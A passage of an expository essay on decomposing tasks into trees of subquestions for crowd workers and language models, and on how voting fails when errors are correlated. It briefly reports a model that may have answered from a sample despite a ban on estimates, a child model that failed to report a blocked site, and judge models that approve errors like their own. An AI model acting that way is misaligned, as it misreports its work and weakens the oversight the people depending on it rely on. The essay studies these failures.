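Normally *d* should fall as the pieces get smaller, but it won't if the subtasks restate the parent, because each one is then as large as the task it came from. If a small change in how workers judge size raises *d* from 30% to 40%, a tree of about ten tasks becomes one that may never finish.

A depth limit would stop such a run, whether the workers are people or models. So would a budget like Ought's, because a worker can't pass on more time than she has. But a run that uses up its budget may still have no answer.

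### Workers who do too little or too much

Soylent, a word-processor add-in from 2010, asked workers on the same marketplace to shorten and proofread paragraphs. Its developers estimated that roughly 30% of results from open-ended tasks were poor, and noticed two opposite habits among workers that caused this.

Some workers did as little as possible. One who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors about *Of Mice and Men* corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", the one word that a web browser would have underlined. Others did too much. One who was asked to reword a phrase replaced a single adjective with ten synonyms. The developers thought that both kinds of worker wanted a clear way to show that they had done the job.

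Soylent limited both habits with a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify. In the first stage, about ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention, and the software keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked. Three to five other workers then rewrite each passage. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences that contain the passage. Finally, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, and nobody votes on their own rewrite.

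A worker who wants to do the minimum can no longer pick the easiest error, because someone else has chosen the passage. An overeager worker can't rewrite the rest of the paragraph. The same division of work could apply to splitting a question. Some workers would list what the answer depends on, others would write a subquestion for each item, and a third group would reject subquestions that overlap or restate the parent.

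Of 126 suggestions for shortening text, 37 were ungrammatical. At the voting stage, workers rejected 19 of those but also 15 grammatical ones, so the share of ungrammatical suggestions fell only from 29% to 20%. On proofreading, Soylent found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them. The four it found but didn't fix were all in passages with another, more obvious error, and workers corrected only that one.

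Some mistakes came from dividing the work. In a piece of technical writing, two workers shortened different passages, and neither could have known what the other would do. One cut the words in brackets and the other cut the main phrase, so the edits didn't match. In other cases, workers voted to delete a phrase but couldn't correct the text around it, which left sentences with the wrong punctuation or capital letters.

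Workers also sometimes met only part of a request. Soylent let people write their own requests, and one was for a picture to illustrate a paragraph, with proof that its licence allowed reuse. Some workers supplied a picture without the proof. The people whose requests succeeded had made the licence condition clear in the title. A parent who needs two things from a child can likewise name both at the start of the subquestion.

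### How a model splits and merges

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes the decomposition as a program. The system stores the input as a variable and gives the root model little more than the input's length and opening. The root model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and sends each piece to a new model call with a question. The code stores the replies, and the root model can count them, join them or send them to another call for merging. At depth 1 the children are ordinary model calls, while at greater depths they can also write programs and make further calls.

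One of the tests gives a model hundreds of general-knowledge questions, each with the ID of the user who asked it. The model has to list every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place. In an easier test, the model has to classify the questions and compare how common the types are. In the table, "pairs" and "counts" stand for these two tests, and scores run from 0 to 100.

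| Method | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | GPT-5, counts | Qwen3-Coder, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Code but no children | 43.9 | 17.3 | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 23.1 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 21.1 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

On the pairs test, much of the gain came from the code alone, without any delegation. Extra depth then helped GPT-5 but mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made far more often than GPT-5. Its children made them too when they could write programs. The two tests have only 20 and 50 tasks, so small differences between depths mean little.

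The first attempt at splitting a task mattered, even though the models often recovered from a bad one. Adding examples of decomposition to GPT-5's prompt improved both that first attempt and the final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks.

More detailed guidance had a larger effect on a set of hard problems with many dependent steps. Letting GPT-5.2 write programs and delegate raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. When it was also told how to split the problems, it scored 32.0% on mathematics and 65.6% overall. Similar instructions without the programming environment lowered the overall score to 28.6%, so the instructions helped only when the model had a way to carry them out.

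The instructions tell the root model to list the steps and note which depend on which. It should copy each question word for word and send it to a child with any earlier answers the child needs. It should check every answer before using it, and put the final answer together without doing any new calculation.

Copying word for word prevents the root model from dropping a condition or adding its own guess to the question. It works well for puzzles whose steps are already written as separate questions, but less well for a sentence that depends on the surrounding text. If the migraine parent copies "How did the second group do?" from a reviewer's notes, the child can't tell which group is meant, so the parent has to add the missing context without changing the question.

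Quality also rose in Turkomatic when someone who understood the whole task helped plan it. This suggests that a designer who can check only a few nodes should start with the first split.

It is less clear whether the splitter or the solver should be the stronger model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the children, and the word-problem experiment of Suau and colleagues also favoured having the strong model write the questions. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), however, found that with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, enlarging the solver raised accuracy much more than enlarging the splitter. Perhaps the smallest of these models couldn't solve even a well-chosen piece, in which case better splitting would hardly help.

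### Knowing when to stop

Models have their own form of runaway decomposition. Without a warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks, while GPT-5 made about ten. In one case, Qwen3-Coder had to determine which of two question types was more common in a list of 3,182 questions, and it wrote a function that made a separate call for every line. It got the right answer, but could probably have done so with far fewer calls. One of its programs stopped after 1,000 questions, so it may have answered from a sample, although the prompt had forbidden estimates.

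Deeper trees add more opportunities for this. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On a task that only required finding a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek was right every time on its own, 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one run, the model spent more than 12 minutes classifying questions step by step and making new calls to check answers it already had.

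In another failure, a child answered from memory instead of from the source. The question asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, which were arbitrary numbers hidden there for the test. At depth 2, DeepSeek never returned those numbers. It replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

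On the counting test, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% alone to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek rose from 0% to 42.1%, then fell to 33.7%. Its improvement from zero is probably misleading. Wang notes that in an early run, DeepSeek found the answers by itself but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so a drop of 15 points amounts to three questions. The evidence that a second layer does harm is therefore weak, and GPT-5's results show that it can help, but there is stronger evidence that it takes extra time.

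*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that ordinary code should decide what to repeat, in what order and when to stop. A model chooses each next action by sampling, so nothing guarantees that it will visit every item or finish. In the paper's example, a three-line loop can fetch and summarise each of eight web pages for a report. This is sensible when the list of items is known, but it doesn't solve the problem of judging how large each piece should be. For example, Qwen3-Coder's thousands of calls came from a loop that worked as written.

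Splitting a task too little can also reduce accuracy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put ten of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model can get a question right three times and still miss it on the fourth. Accuracy did not drop on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning.

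These results suggest batching easy questions and giving each hard one its own node. Labelling a line as a question about a place takes almost no reasoning, so a child can label many lines in one call, which is roughly the instruction in the warning added for Qwen3-Coder. Comparing the designs of two trials takes more reasoning, so each comparison should have its own call.

### What gets lost between parent and child

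A well-sized subquestion can still leave out something the child needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, gives an example from a contract-review tool. The model in charge, Claude Opus 4.8, delegated the programming to a second model that could see only the text of each request. The uploaded contract was in a field called "file_data", but Opus left that name out of its request. The second model tried "content", "data" and "b64" instead, so the finished tool never read the contract.

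The benchmark sorts such failures by where the information was lost. In a hand-off loss, the parent had the field name but didn't pass it on. In an elicitation gap, the parent never obtained the name. In an implementation error, the child had the name but still wrote incorrect code. The distinction matters for repairing a tree because a better child would fix only the implementation error.

People lose information in the same way. Soylent's workers missed that one writer had meant "GUIs", not "GUI", because they didn't know, and hadn't been told, that a GUI is a graphical user interface. A person who sees that something is missing may ask about it if the system lets her, whereas the programming model guessed.

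A child can also fail to report information its parent needs. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a parent model asked a child to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules on automated access blocked the child, which didn't report the problem, so the parent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If the child had reported the block instead of just failing to answer, the parent would have had a reason to try another source. The study also found that parents trusted a child's research less than their own, even when their instructions described the child as a specialist in factual questions.

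The parent can also add unsupported information. *Lost in Delegation* reports that models sometimes did this in the questions they delegated, although they also did it when working alone. In the migraine tree, the parent could ask "What placebo did the trial use?" about an abstract that never mentions a placebo.

### Missing pieces and wrong order

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, give the most detailed count of the problems that structure fixes in a model's plans. They had four models turn rules for a customer-service centre into workflow graphs, which show the actions and how they depend on each other. One rule raises a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds for three minutes, then ends the conversation if nobody has answered.

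The researchers compared a single long prompt with several structured methods. In the fullest of these, one model call selects the relevant kinds of action and condition, a second writes a compact outline, and ordinary software expands the outline into the finished graph. They tested each method on 635 rules that a program generated from templates.

With the single prompt, models usually chose the right actions but got their details wrong when a rule had many parts. GPT-5.3-chat wrote all the conditions correctly for about 93% of the simplest rules, and for almost none of those with more than 15 pairs of conditions and actions. With the full system, it wrote them all correctly for more than 55% of rules with 13 to 15 pairs.

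The structured methods roughly halved the number of incomplete plans, from 12.6 to 5.7 per 100 prompts. Ordering errors, such as making the first action wait for the second, were the largest category, at 49.5% of all failures, and were much harder to reduce. The full system reduced them from 12.5 to 9.1 per 100 prompts, but one simpler method raised them to 13.7. Mix-ups between "and" and "or" hardly changed under any method.

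Iyer and colleagues' numbers fit the explanation that structure removes many omissions and leaves most ordering errors in place. This is simpler than their own claim that structure converts omissions into ordering errors. The counts depend on a model's written explanations of what was wrong, which the researchers sorted by keyword, so they show trends more reliably than exact rates.

In a question tree, a parent might put subquestions in the wrong order, such as by asking how much better patients did on the drug than on the placebo before asking whether there was a placebo. Software that checks whether every listed subquestion has an answer won't catch this error. It could if the parent also had to state which subquestions depend on which, as in the instructions for GPT-5.2, but the check will be unreliable if the parent gets the dependencies wrong.

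In the same study, the researchers also tried dividing the work into writing a plan and then filling it in, but the models dropped details in the second step instead. Splitting a task helps only if each step becomes easier. A parent that plans 15 comparisons and gives all 15 to one child has moved the hard part without making it smaller.

### Merging answers that are all correct

A parent can produce a complete answer while merging and then fail to return it. On one of the tasks about pairs of users, Qwen3-Coder split the list into batches, had its children classify the questions, and built the complete list of pairs in code. It then treated the result as unreliable and repeated the process five times. When the system finally prompted it for an answer, it ignored the stored list and wrote a new answer, which was wrong. Code can join subanswers reliably, but here the model still had to choose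 which result to return.

*Uno-Orchestra* (2026) includes a milder version among its failure categories, "premature aggregation", in which the parent returns an intermediate result without doing the last step. On the frog question, a parent would do this if it received the two volumes and reported the frog's volume as the number of cells.

Other merges fail because the split separated things that belonged together. Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest run of one letter in AABBBBBCC, and the parent splits the string into AABBB and BBCC. The children correctly answer three and two. The parent takes the larger number and answers three, but the correct answer is five, because the split divided the run of Bs.

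*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured how often runs and carries cross block boundaries when software splits a problem. In strings of 11 to 83 symbols, a run crossed a boundary about 34% of the time. In sums of numbers with 8 to 23 digits, a carry crossed a boundary about 77% of the time, so joining the blocks' answers would have given the wrong total even if every answer was right.

The parent has to ask a different question here, because replacing the children with people or better models would change nothing. If each child also reports the runs at both ends of its piece, the parent can see that three Bs at the end of one piece continue into two more at the start of the next. In ordinary text, such connections between pieces are harder to anticipate. One child may read that patients on the drug improved greatly, while another reads that half of them dropped out. Each finding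 is accurate, but someone has to ask whether the patients who stayed were the ones who had improved.

### Which failures follow the worker

The table groups the failures by their most likely cause. The grouping is a judgement, because none of the studies gave people and models the same tasks to split.

| Cause | Failure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and attention | Doing the minimum | One correction in a paragraph full of errors | Pay plays no part, though a model may still stop early |
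| Pay and attention | Leaving a task undone | Nobody takes it | A call can fail, but it doesn't wait for a willing worker |
| Pay and attention in people, training or prompting in models | Doing too much | Ten synonyms for one word | A call for every line, or endless checking |
| Missing context | Losing something the answer needs | Not knowing what a GUI is | Leaving out the name of a field |
| Missing context | Pieces that don't fit together | Two edits that clash | Likely when children can't see each other's work |
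| The task itself | No clear point at which to stop splitting | Runs that never end | Repeated calls, unless the system sets a limit |
| The task itself | A fact that spans two pieces | Correct answers, wrong merge | Correct answers, wrong merge |

A designer who replaces people with models no longer has to worry about tasks that nobody takes, but she may have to limit the number of model calls. She has to pass on the right context whether the workers are people or models. Better pay and voting can help with careless human work, but voting will not supply a fact that all the workers lack.

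Failures from the task itself are the easiest to overlook because every node's work can seem correct on its own. The best time to look for them is before the children start. For each cut, the parent can check whether anything in the answer depends on material from both sides. If so, it can keep that material together or have one child compare the two sides.

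## Asking several workers the same subquestion

Even when a question is split well, workers sometimes misread their subquestion or skim the text. The usual precaution is to give the same subquestion to several workers and take the most common answer. In the migraine tree, the parent could ask three children whether the trial had a placebo and accept the answer that at least two of them give.

Voting removes errors that workers make separately but not errors they share, so the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap.

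### What a vote can remove

Suppose each child answers a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

Now suppose that half the time all three workers give the same answer, as copies of one model might, and otherwise they answer independently. The vote is then right 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 99.3% = 97.1% of the time.

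| How often all three share one answer | Majority is right | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never, except by chance | 99.3% | 7 |
| Half the time | 97.1% | 29 |
| Always | 95% | 50 |

A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent workers:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of workers and ρ is the average correlation between two workers' errors. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only about 2.6 independent ones. However many workers there are, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand workers are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

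The formula describes an average over many questions. On any one question, extra workers help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. *Odds Law* proves that if this holds for every question, a large enough majority will be right even when errors are correlated, and the correlation only slows the improvement. On a question that most workers get wrong, adding workers makes the vote worse:

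| Workers who would get this question right | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

A subquestion with a misleading wording can easily belong in the second row.

### People judging film reviews

Ought's film-review experiment shows how hard it can be to combine people's judgments. For each tree, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a root claim whose truth or falsehood they were at least 90% sure of. Judges had to tell the true claims from the false ones.

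Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all, on three versions of each tree:

| Version | What a judge saw | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The root claim alone | 826 |
| Depth 1 | The root claim, with quotes for and against it | 344 |
| Depth 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims, plus any rebuttal quotes | 1,552 |

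Depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence, and they couldn't. Their median credence, or stated probability, was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

At depth 2, each step had seven or eight judges on average. Ought ranked their credences from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen percentile, and passed the step if it was above a threshold. Using the 50th percentile (the median) with a threshold of 50% is roughly a majority vote, and a lower percentile gives doubters more power. Ought then combined the steps using the weakest-link rule.

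Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the tree accepts. After seeing the data, Ought chose for each depth the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| Version | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
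| Depth 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Depth 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

At its best setting, the depth-2 tree was usually right when it accepted a claim, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. Unlike in a majority vote, one judge who gave a step 10% could make the whole tree reject the claim, because with seven or eight judges the 1st percentile is almost the lowest credence. Adding judges under this rule makes rejection more likely whether or not the claim is true.

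Other settings did much worse. Taking the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. Taking the median with a threshold of 75% gave the same precision but a recall of only 0.25. About half the claims were true, so accepting claims at random would have given a precision of about 0.5.

The results depended so heavily on the setting because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned towards "true", with an average credence above 50% for most steps, including most of the claims that experts had written as false. Some true claims convinced nearly every judge, but the judges did not agree as closely about any false claim.

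Adding judges reduces the effect of their disagreement but not of their shared bias. If people rate a false claim 60% likely to be true on average, a larger group will only bring the average closer to 60%. Using the most doubtful judge's rating counteracts the bias but also leads to rejecting many true claims.

Precision would probably be lower than 0.91 on a new set of trees, because Ought fitted the settings to these ones. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and chose ones that a small tree could support. The results did not show a clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, and some depth-2 judges saw more text. Trees for false claims more often contained a step that judges found very weak, so the experiment shows that people who each see one step can catch some bad arguments.

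### Mistakes that most judges made

To find out why trees failed, Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At this setting, a false claim passes only if about three-quarters of the judges at every step rate it above 50%, so most judges shared these mistakes. Ought lists nine trees with these errors, one more than its precision figure implies.

In eight of the nine, judges overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he discussed the film's politics and that he was excited it was spreading. But he wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, and there was no subclaim that he wanted them to see its political statement. The person writing rebuttals could only quote the review, which made it hard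 to point out that evidence was missing.

Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were too complex, and three had ambiguous or figurative evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and judges took this literally. The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from other parts of the review but not from any short quote.

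More judges would have read the same two quotes and probably made the same mistake. A judge who had seen that one of the activists was a college graduate would have been more useful than ten who hadn't.

The trees also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. In six of them, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, one review described a series of scenes in a way that made the film sound good, but no single sentence said so. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12. Extra judges can't correct these errors either, since the problem is in the material they all receive.

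### Why people share errors

People can also make the same mistakes when the material is sound. In the Moses experiment, people overlooked the wrong name in more than half of their answers, so a vote on such a question would more likely confirm the mistake than correct it. The same can happen with an ambiguous question if the wrong reading comes to mind more easily than the right one.

Contact between workers makes this worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites research in which seeing other people's predictions made opinions less diverse and could make the group less accurate. It adds that AI assistance is a new kind of influence, because many people may privately consult the same source. If five contractors all paste a subquestion into the same chatbot, the parent may be paying each of them for the same opinion.

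Research on the "crowd within" found that averaging one person's repeated estimates improves accuracy less than averaging estimates from different people.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a human crowd often does only modestly better than a randomly chosen member, and that crowds may owe their reputation to the striking successes people remember.

### Copies of one model

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly errors are correlated between copies of a model. Twenty-eight models accepted or rejected items in four tests, which included judging whether a program worked and whether evidence supported a claim. Each model judged every item several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

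Li and Hai treated each judgment as the result of a factor common to both workers and a factor specific to the worker who made it. Their "latent correlation" is the share due to the common factor, from 0 to 1. Between repeated samples from the same model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples hardly reduced the loss from mistakes.

Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model repeats it in all 15 random samples. In tests that included versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so repeated sampling misses a larger share of their errors. The paper suggests that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be the cause, but it doesn't test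 either explanation.

Voting works even less well for estimates such as the number of cells in a frog. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 models about 529 such quantities. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large and one ten times too small would cancel out in an average.

Combining 30 answers from one model canceled little of the error, typically reducing it by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906, so 30 answers were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones.

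This correlation arose because a model was wrong in the same direction each time it answered a given question, not because the copies influenced one another. Subtracting the model's average error on that question left essentially random errors. For example, every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, although this explained only a small part of the shared error. People's estimates of size also drift towards the middle of the range, so a group of people could have a similar problem.

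More randomness changed the error by about 1% at most. *Model Capability Dominates* gave each voting copy a different strategy on mathematics problems, and this did not help. The models in the estimation study had no more than 72 billion parameters and ran with their thinking modes off, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger models.

### Does a different model help?

A second model has different weights, but it may have learned from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

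*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, but even after correcting for this, the paper found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. If a parent asks a second model to check a subanswer, that model may therefore approve an error it would have made itself.

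Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which give every model the same tempting wrong option. Tan and colleagues let models write their own answers and found less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This doesn't contradict the 60% figure, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the larger Llama model probably answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly.

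So a second model is likely to catch some errors that another copy would miss. For pairs of open models from different families, Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6. They also give the error rate that remains when a majority vote has an unlimited number of members:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the latent correlation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If every model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the vote still fails about 14% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it fails about 1.7% of the time, so voting removes roughly two-thirds of the errors. The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real ones aren't.

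Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote.

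Choosing only strong models doesn't necessarily help. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using copies of each, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

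A designer who knows which model is best at a certain kind of subquestion may do better to use that model alone. Otherwise, a mixed group at least protects her against relying only on a bad one.

People's errors are probably more varied than models', but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, so this result doesn't show how often several people, or several models, would make the same error about a methods section.

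### A million steps without an error

Copies of one model can still correct each other when their errors are mostly random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

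The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The prompt contained the previous move, the positions of the disks and a simple strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went into the prompt for the next call.

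For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. If the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about one in a thousand, whereas without voting a mistake somewhere would be almost certain.

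The program solved the puzzle without an error. Because the formula depends on errors being independent, Meyerson and colleagues had first run the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move was wrong in both runs. At around one mistake per thousand moves, each run would have had about ten mistakes, and if the model always failed on the same moves, all ten would have appeared in both runs.

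The task kept most errors independent. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so the model didn't have to fill gaps with misconceptions from training. The strategy allowed only one correct answer for each move, and on almost every move the model was far more likely to give that answer than any other.

The researchers also discarded answers that were more than 750 tokens long or in the wrong format. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake about which moves were legal, noticed a contradiction and kept repeating the same reasoning. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding overlong and misformatted answers greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A tree of film reviews could use the same filter, although a long answer to a hard question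 isn't necessarily a sign of confusion.

Even this task had a shared error. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Several wrong answers contained the same illegal move but different new positions, so the program counted them as different answers, which may have helped the right answer win. If the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, voting would have chosen it every time.

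The experiment tested only whether a model could carry out a plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy. A short computer program could also solve the puzzle. In a smaller test, the researchers had models split multiplication problems and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, this solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But each of these problems has one right answer that anyone can work out, unlike the question of whether a reviewer admires a heroine.

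### How to use the votes

Disagreement between workers is useful information, so a parent should collect their answers before the workers see each other's. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of models read one another's estimates and revise their own. Three rounds of this reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but barely changed their shared error. Models that revised their answers alone did at least as well. A parent who saw only the final answers would mistake the agreement for evidence that they were correct.

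The parent also has to decide how many approvals to require. If accepting a bad step is much worse than rejecting a good one, a simple majority may be too lenient. Li and Hai used half of their items to set the number of approvals according to how bad each kind of mistake is, then tested the rule on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25, and their rule reduced it to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the benefit came from accounting for how bad each mistake is, which a designer can do without measuring how the workers' errors are correlated.

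When a subquestion depends on missing evidence, changing what the workers see may help more than changing how they vote. Suppose three copies of a model read the same paragraph of the migraine paper and all say that the trial had a placebo. The parent could then give one child the rest of the methods section and another the table describing the comparison group, instead of asking a fourth copy to read the same paragraph. If either child finds that the comparison group received usual care, the parent should go back to the text, even if the vote is still three to one for a placebo.

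## From a wrong node to a wrong root

Some subanswers will be wrong even after a vote. A wrong subanswer may make the tree's conclusion wrong, or it may have no effect because the root didn't depend on it.

Suppose the root has three children and each child has three of its own, which makes 13 nodes. In the simplest model, the root answer is right only if all *n* nodes are right, and each node is right with probability *p* regardless of the others. The chance of a right root answer is then pⁿ. The table shows this chance for workers who are each right 95% of the time.

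| Who answers each node | Node is right | Root is right |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 95% | 51% |
| Majority of three independent workers | 99.3% | 91% |
| Majority of three who all share one answer half the time | 97.1% | 69% |

For the root to be right 90% of the time, each of the 13 nodes could be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. In a tree of 195 nodes, the limit would be about 0.05%.

Voting can offset this if errors are independent. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if a worker errs once in a thousand steps, the winning answer at each step needs a two-vote lead for a 90% chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. For a million steps, it needs a three-vote lead.

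### Why real trees depart from the model

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had language models work out the value-added tax on 40 invented sales. Each case took five steps: classify the goods, decide which country's tax applies, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the buyer or the seller must account for the tax. A wrong classification can cause errors in every later step, so the errors aren't independent, and the paper calls the product of step accuracies "a reference point, not an assumption".

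Choosing unrelated questions doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Liu and colleagues paired problems from different branches of mathematics, but warn that a shared format or a problem's position in the prompt could still link the errors.

Dependence between errors can make the root more reliable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that, within one chain of reasoning, a model erred on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. For the same average error rate, errors that bunch together leave more runs with no errors. If the 13 nodes were always right or wrong together, the root would be right 95% of the time, compared with 51% if their errors were independent. Bunching does harm when the tree can tolerate a single mistake, for example because the parent accepts the answer most of its children give.

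A wrong result also does harm when several answers rely on it. In *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents answered 58 questions about the records of invented companies. In one set of support tickets, customers described the same login problem in different words before and after a software release. An agent that counted it as two problems would give a wrong answer to every later question about the number of complaints. Questions that failed because the agent reused a result from another question accounted for 29% of lost points. The mistakes that started these chains accounted for about another 13%, so each point lost to an initial mistake led to the loss of roughly two more.

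Other wrong answers are harmless. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) analyses a program that puts questions to an unreliable model and skips any question whose answer already follows from answers it has accepted. When only one answer is wrong, the program never accepts it if a correct answer has already settled the point, so the order of the questions can matter. Once the migraine parent knows that the comparison patients received only their usual care, he doesn't need to ask about a placebo, which someone might otherwise invent.

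Parents and automatic checks also repair some mistakes. If they catch and correct a share *q* of wrong answers, Santos gives the accuracy of a node as

p + (1 − p)q

If p is 95% and q is 50%, each node ends up right 97.5% of the time, and the root of the 13-node tree ends up right 72% of the time.

The model is also too optimistic because a root can be wrong even when every subanswer is right. In an example from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), the task was to name the paternal grandmother of the 7th Earl of Eglinton. A weak language model at the root generated a subquestion about the earl's mother instead of his father, and then one about her parents. The model that did the searching returned accurate facts each time, but the final answer was wrong.

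A designer who has measured *p* at the leaves therefore can't assume that it applies higher up the tree. In *PRoH* (2025), a question-answering system, 43% of errors arose in writing the final answer, 33% in planning, and the fewest in finding answers to the subquestions. When Santos gave each of the five tax steps to a separate worker, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last step, which had to combine the others' results.

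### Which way the workers err

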